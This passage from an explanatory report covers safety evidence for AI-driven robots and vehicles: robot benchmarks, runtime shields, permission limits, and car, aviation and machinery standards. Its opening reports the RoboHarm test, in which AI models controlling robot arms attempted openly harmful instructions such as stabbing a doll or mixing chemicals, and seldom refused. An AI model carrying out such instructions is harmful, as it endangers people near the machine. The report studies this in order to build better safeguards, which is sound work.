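Tests on real hardware have produced similar evidence. In September 2026 the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2) controlled two-armed robots and received five openly hazardous instructions. Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, mentions stabbing a baby doll, mixing chemicals and putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, counts 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task.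 Refusals in 7% of trials are not quite consistent with attempts in 97%, so the two figures probably count different things. Argon was not tested, so the results do not contradict its 99.5% score, but a high benchmark score on disguised requests may not carry over to a robot arm.

### No complete list of hazards

An analyst can list most of what might go wrong with the bracket-picking robot, such as a dropped part, a trapped hand or a fall. The hazard analysis for the X-62A worked the same way, command by command. A household humanoid's tasks and surroundings are too open-ended for such a list. If it may meet 200 kinds of object, do 20 things with each, and do them in 10 settings that differ in who is present, there are 40,000 combinations. To be 95% confident that a given combination goes wrong less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, testing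 every combination would take about four and a half years, and the tests would still miss any situation that nobody had thought to include.

A developer can avoid the problem by limiting the robot to a short list of tasks, as in effect happened in the factory trial. This makes it possible again to write a hazard list that people can check, but the robot loses the flexibility that makes a foundation model attractive.

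Another reply is that the worst physical harms do not depend on the task. The energy of a moving arm is

E = ½mv²

An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg carries 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second, but only 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed. The energy at a given speed is the same whether the robot is folding towels or sorting brackets, and a limit on how hard it may push can also stay the same across tasks. A conventional controller can therefore enforce limits on speed and force without any information about the instruction. These limits are a good safeguard against bumping and crushing, and better than anything the benchmarks offer.

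A force limit works less well once the robot picks something up. A push of 20 newtons spread over 20 square centimetres of padded hand exerts a gentle pressure of 10 kilopascals. The same push through a knife edge touching a tenth of a square millimetre exerts 20,000 times that pressure. Engineers could set a lower limit for knives, but the robot would then have to recognise that it is holding one, and the guarantee would again depend on a learned network.

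A robot can cause harm with hardly any force, for example by slowly pouring hot coffee onto someone's hand. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model is off by 0.96 seconds on average when it has to find a particular moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. At 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late would add about 48 millilitres to the cup. A robot can also bring the wrong medicine, or bring the right medicine to the wrong patient, while staying well within every limit on force and speed. Setting down a pair of scissors can be safe in an empty room but dangerous with a child present, even if the robot moves in the same way.

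### A small module that engineers can verify

Two proposals from 2026 try to get firmer guarantees without analysing the large model. One is the design by Corsi and colleagues, in which engineers verify only a small safety network and a runtime shield covers whatever they could not prove. The team tested it in three simulated settings, one of them with two different large models:

| Simulated setting | Safety sensors | Success, no shield | Success, with shield | Violations, no shield | Steps overridden |
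|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat playground | Position | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 11 lidar distances | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, VLA | 11 lidar distances | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | Position and heading | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

With the shield on, violations fell to zero in every row. Override rates were low, but the success rate with the VLA still dropped by 12 percentage points when the shield replaced about one action in 88. That drop is far larger than the 2.7% of runs that had ended in a violation without the shield. Perhaps the replacement actions kept the robot away from an obstacle without moving it nearer to its goal. In the playground, the shield overrode some actions even though the unshielded robot had broken no limit.

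The indoor robot also made 18 runs through a real room with the shield on, reaching its goal in 61% of them and hitting nothing. Without the shield it reached its goal just as often but collided in 27.8% of runs, or five if there were again 18. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time, so the shield very probably helped. Still, 18 runs without a collision show only, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate with the shield is below about 15%. The shield intervened on 7.8% of steps, more often than in simulation.

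The outdoor results concern staying inside a boundary with an acceptable heading, and they come only from a simulation in which the robot's legs always completed the commanded movement. The indoor robot had just three actions (turn left, turn right, go forward) and a top speed of about a quarter of a metre per second. Corsi and colleagues write that their method is not restricted to such short lists of actions, but they have not shown it on anything like Apollo 2's hands, which have 22 degrees of freedom each, and a safety network small enough to verify may be too small for tasks such as tying a knot.

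### What a model can do and what it may do

The other proposal is to separate a model's capabilities from its permissions. Popular AI concludes from RoboHarm that refusals can help but are a weak boundary, so the machine itself needs limits. For instance, a hospital robot might be able to open any cabinet, but an ordinary electronic lock would keep the medicine drawer shut until a pharmacist approves, however someone words the request.

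Zheng and colleagues propose a general version of this, in which a foundation model helps describe the scene and suggest plans but never controls the machine directly. Each learned component has a written contract stating the conditions it needs, such as sensor quality and response time, and the properties its output should have. Independent software checks the output wherever someone can specify what counts as correct, and a verified controller takes over if the system is about to exceed a limit. The proposal is a research agenda, not a tested system, and it takes the opposite approach to Gemini Robotics, whose VLA sends its output to the motors.

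Someone has to write the permissions, so part of the hazard list is still needed. Permissions work best for things that engineers can identify without a learned network, such as a drawer, a room or a tool with an electronic tag. Keeping a robot from putting a glass down near the edge of a table is harder, and Corsi and colleagues say their design cannot yet do it. No lock or speed limit would prevent this, and the robot's lidar readings don't show that the object is glass.

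## The rules written for learned systems

Someone has to decide what evidence of safety is enough before a company puts a humanoid on a production line or a city admits driverless taxis. DO-178C and ISO 26262 rely on specifications that engineers can trace into code, and a trained network has no such specifications. Committees have therefore been drafting new rules for cars and aircraft since about 2019, and for machines more recently. Some of these rules are laws, and others are voluntary standards that bind a company only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. In December 2026, several of the most important were still drafts or had not taken effect.

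### Car standards for harm without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm that a car causes even though every part works as designed. If a low sun dazzles a camera and the car fails to brake for a cyclist, the standard classes the camera's weakness as a functional insufficiency and the sun as the triggering condition that exposes it. Developers must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who falls asleep because the car seems to steer itself.

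The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can deal with a known hazard by improving the design or by narrowing the operational design domain, as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from roads likely to flood. They must search for unknown hazards with varied tests and road driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

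Statistics can help engineers decide when to stop searching. Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 unusual events and engineers sort them into kinds, 50 of which have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard formula, puts the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind at about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The estimate assumes that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, and it does not measure how dangerous the new kind will be.

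ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers start from a vehicle-level hazard and derive requirements for the network, then for its data. If a car has to detect pedestrians at night, for example, the data specification might set how many night images the dataset needs, how far away the pedestrians should be, and how many should wear dark clothing. Developers also have to check the labels, record where the data came from and keep the dataset up to date. An assessor can then trace a hazard to the data meant to address it, much as an aviation assessor traces a requirement to a line of code. The link is weaker than in aviation because a network trained on suitable images can still learn to rely on an irrelevant cue.

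UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the original drafting. The standard lists many topics that the case must address, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. If the case claims that a car almost never passes a stopped school bus, each violation counts against the claim, even when nobody is hurt.

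### The UN regulation on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely matched texts on automated driving that differ in legal effect (Inside Global Tech, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before sale, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

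Regulation No. 185 was not in force in December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave its expected start as about a month after adoption, but the legal process takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30, which gave them six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them object. Otherwise, it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The template has no such waiting period. The United States and China were among those that voted to establish it on June 24, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that collects UN vehicle documents.

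Both texts require the manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, run a safety management system that auditors check, and submit a safety case. Its evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, adds that authorities would judge whether the simulator is credible and could demand demonstrations or further tests.

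The performance requirements are broad. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means the automated driving system. No finite set of tests can establish this, and the texts do not set a maximum crash rate that would make it measurable. The forum's records, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describe an approach that relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This makes the approving authority's assessment of the safety case especially important. Other countries recognise its approval, so a weak review could allow an unsafe vehicle onto the roads in many countries.

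After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems and report significant ones to the authorities. Each vehicle must also record safety-related data that others can retrieve in a standard format. With this data, an authority would rely less on the company's account of a crash. Relying on the company's account was a problem when California officials met Cruise in October 2023.

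European Union type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require a safety management system, an assessment of traffic scenarios and reports from vehicles in use. The new UN texts extend this kind of assessment to more countries and also cover cars that drive themselves only part of the time.

### Gaps that the UN delegates are still working on

Delegates began work on revisions before Regulation No. 185 had taken effect. A British review, listed among the October 2026 papers by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), compared the regulation's requirements with its assessment provisions. It found requirements with no specific assessment, assessments with no corresponding requirement, and differences in wording between requirements and assessments. A manufacturer and an authority could therefore disagree about what evidence a requirement needs.

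Japan raised the problem of end-to-end driving systems, which can respond flexibly and need less detailed maps. Investigators may be unable to see how such a system reached a decision, reproduce a failure or find its root cause. Japan proposed that delegates identify the issues, then decide whether these systems need their own requirements, before amending the text. For now, the same general requirements apply to end-to-end networks and systems made of separate parts.

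Another British paper suggests requirements for when a car does not receive expected remote support. Waymo's cars were in this position at dark junctions during the San Francisco blackout. The Netherlands wants to regulate how companies manage data, training, testing and changes to a model, so that authorities would not have to reapprove the model after every update. That would suit software that changes every few weeks. But the Waymo release that caused cars to pass school buses had presumably gone through the company's own process, so an authority would still need a way to check individual updates.

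The European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators that could reveal rising risk before crashes accumulate. The research used a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was compared with a stretch of normal driving, both chosen at random, an indicator based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. An indicator based on the time left before a collision did so about 83% of the time. These general measures help track average risk, but developers also need indicators for specific violations, because a car can keep a perfect following distance while driving into a closed lane.

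### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The Act sets the standard of safety at that of careful and competent human drivers and makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. Operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board need a licence. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

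The main authorisation scheme was not yet operating in July 2026 (Gardner, 2026). Ministers still had to make the secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licences and monitoring, and the government aims for full implementation in the second half of 2027. Gardner expects the UN requirements to shape the technical side of approval. The Act goes further than the UN text in the duties it places on companies and the criminal offences it creates.

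### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and mirrors. No authority approves a car before sale, but NHTSA can check compliance afterwards. Federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley notes. That makes compliance easy to test, but it also makes it hard to write a standard for something as open-ended as driving well. No federal standard yet specifies how safely an automated system must drive.

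Tesla's Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, does not fit the existing standards. Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of these cars on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and describes an examination of the technical data behind Tesla's certification, including any decision that some standards did not apply.

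This audit concerns Tesla's compliance with NHTSA's vehicle standards, such as those for brakes and mirrors. It does not cover the driving software, so neither passing nor failing will show how well the software drives, including whether the car stops for school buses.

A week later NHTSA followed the audit with a Special Order, a legal demand for sworn answers to 21 requests. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reports penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. In one request, NHTSA asks which standards Tesla considers inapplicable to a car with no driver. Lambert expects Tesla's defence to centre on this question, since most of the standards assume that a person is driving.

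The braking standard requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). A driverless car can brake without a pedal, so the rule may serve no purpose for such a car, but it is still the law. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the Cybercab. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of October 30 and marked the whole response confidential, so outsiders cannot assess its argument.

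The robotaxi company Zoox had faced the same problem three years earlier, when regulators investigated it for self-certifying a vehicle without a steering wheel (Fortune, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reports that Zoox petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July 2026. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards, with eight rule changes under way, including ones on brake pedals, windscreen wipers and mirrors. The UN forum made equivalent changes in June, amending about 90 regulations so that they still apply to vehicles without driver controls.

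Complaints about how Tesla's robotaxis drive go through a separate process. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that the driving system speeds near schools. The agency opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition. NHTSA listed no crashes or injuries.

NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but it has only voluntary guidance on how developers should show that an automated system is safe. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary framework for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles. It is now updating its 2017 guidance and is accepting public comments until July 31, 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases, work zones, remote assistance, encounters with emergency workers and behaviour after a crash. Cruise and Waymo have had failures in several of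 these areas, but guidance alone would not require companies to test for them.

### Machine learning in civil aircraft

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that aircraft developers have begun to use machine learning for tasks such as seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its main guidance on such systems in March 2024. It covers networks that assist people or work in a team with them, but not networks that fly an aircraft with little or no human involvement, which belong to a higher level. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications based on the same approach and opened them to public comment.

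EASA's method, called learning assurance, adds data and training to the usual steps of design and verification. Take a network that finds a runway in a camera image:

1. The developers write requirements for the network and define its operational design domain, such as the approach angles, distances, types of runway and weather.
2. They specify and collect data that cover this domain, check the labels, and keep a separate test set that plays no part in training.
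3. They train the network, record how they did so, and check its accuracy on the test set and its stability under small changes to the input.
4. They convert the network into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because rounding or compression can change its answers.
5. They check the finished component against the original requirements, and check again that the data were complete and representative.

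Some of these steps are easier to state than to carry out. For example, an engineer can count the images taken in fog, but it is harder to show that they represent all the fog an aircraft will encounter. EASA therefore commissioned a two-year research project from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find concrete ways to meet the agency's objectives.

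SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to turn such objectives into a process that manufacturers and regulators can both use. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued that month, still lists ED-324 as under development.

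The draft treats data as part of the design. Developers have to write requirements for the data, trace those requirements to the network's intended function, and verify that the data meet them. The program that runs the network still has to meet DO-178C, including its code coverage requirements. For the trained network, developers instead have to show that their test data cover the operational design domain and that the network performs well on data it has not seen.

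The first edition covers networks that finish learning before they enter service. It would not cover a network that kept adjusting its weights in flight, and a retrained network counts as a changed design that needs new evidence. The draft also concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. EUROCAE's working group listed a separate document on reinforcement learning with a target date of mid-2027. The standard would therefore not fully cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning, like those on the X-62A, even if their weights were frozen.

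### Industrial robots and machines

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the workplace around it. The standard relies on safety functions that limit what any controller can do, such as a stop, a speed limit or a minimum distance from people. It has no separate method for judging a neural network.

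For example, a robot may have to stop before an approaching person can reach it. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second. The basic calculation adds the distances that both of them cover:

person: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m

robot, before braking: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

robot, while braking: ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m

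The total is 0.89 metres. Engineers add allowances to this for sensor errors and for the person's reach. The result is the same whether a neural network or a fixed program moves the arm.

The equipment that performs such a function must meet a reliability rating, commonly performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known reliability of sensors, relays and other parts, and from how the design detects faults. They have no similar calculation for a network that is supposed to detect people, so a certified scanner is much easier to justify.

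This kind of separation distance is not enough for a humanoid, because a robot 1.7 metres tall could fall onto someone standing well beyond the 0.89 metres in the example. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, but it was still a draft in 2026. Until it is finished, manufacturers have no agreed international requirements for how such a robot should stop safely.

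The EU Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, will replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to involve an independent assessment body in certifying any machine-learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function. The neural network that a factory robot uses to pick up brackets would not trigger this requirement if a conventional scanner protects the workers. A learned model that the factory relied on to detect people and stop the robot probably would.

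The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider how a machine's behaviour may change after sale. A self-evolving system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space for movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers only networks that keep learning in use or all networks whose behaviour came from training. The wider reading would require independent assessment for many more networks that no longer learn.

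### Classical evidence and its replacements

Across all three industries, the new rules keep much of the classical process but change what counts as evidence:

| Classical evidence | Counterpart for a learned system | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed requirement for each function | A requirement for the whole component, with a data specification | A network can learn the wrong cue from data that meet the specification |
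| Code coverage: tests reach every part of the program | Scenario coverage: tests include the listed conditions and combinations | Conditions that nobody listed |
| Stability margin: how far gain or delay can change before the loop becomes unstable | Tested operating region: the range of conditions in which failures are acceptably rare | Errors in the simulator, and how suddenly performance falls outside the region |
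| Fixed release, with new evidence for each change | Monitored updates, with staged release and reports from the field | Rare faults that appear only after wide release |

Scenario coverage is similar to code coverage but harder to interpret. Suppose engineers describe a road with five factors, such as weather, light and traffic, and divide each into four bands. This gives 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, but sixteen well-chosen tests can include every pair of bands from different factors at least once. Those tests may still miss a fault that appears only in fog, at night and near roadworks, because it depends on three bands. Engineers know which conditions they have to cover in a program because the code defines them, but they have to choose the factors for a road themselves. If they leave out police officers directing traffic, their tests can reach 100% coverage without including that situation.

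### The dispute over safety cases

The UN texts and UL 4600 both make the safety case the centre of the evidence. Supporters see this as more demanding than a fixed test, because a developer can tune a car to pass 50 published tests and the results may show little about other situations. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the evidence covers the whole domain, so an assessor can challenge any assumption, ask for the missing test and refuse approval if the answer is poor. Safety cases can also adapt to new designs, whereas a rule that specifies a brake pedal ties the regulator to the cars that existed when it was written.

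Critics reply that the developer chooses the claims, the evidence and often the threshold for acceptable risk. People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was already safe. Developers could easily make the same assumption about a driverless fleet that has driven millions of miles safely.

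The critics are right about the incentive, and an outside audit does not necessarily remove it. An auditor may check only that the developer followed its own process, while the developer keeps its targets private, as Waymo does with the numerical targets behind its safety case. The gaps Britain found between the UN regulation's requirements and its assessments would make such a limited audit easier. But a return to fixed tests alone would leave most of the operating domain unexamined, and nobody has proposed a list of tests long enough to cover driving in a city.

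Regulators could also combine the two methods by setting pass/fail tests for behaviour they can specify, such as staying stopped for a school bus until its signals end, and using the safety case for the rest. The safety case is a stronger check if the developer has to commit to its thresholds before seeing the results, and if an independent assessor can examine the raw data and refuse approval. Regulation No. 185 lets authorities refuse approval but sets no numerical thresholds. American federal rules do not require a safety case.

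Fixed standards do not solve the separate problem of secrecy. The rule about the Cybercab's brakes is very specific, yet the public cannot read Tesla's explanation of how the car complies.
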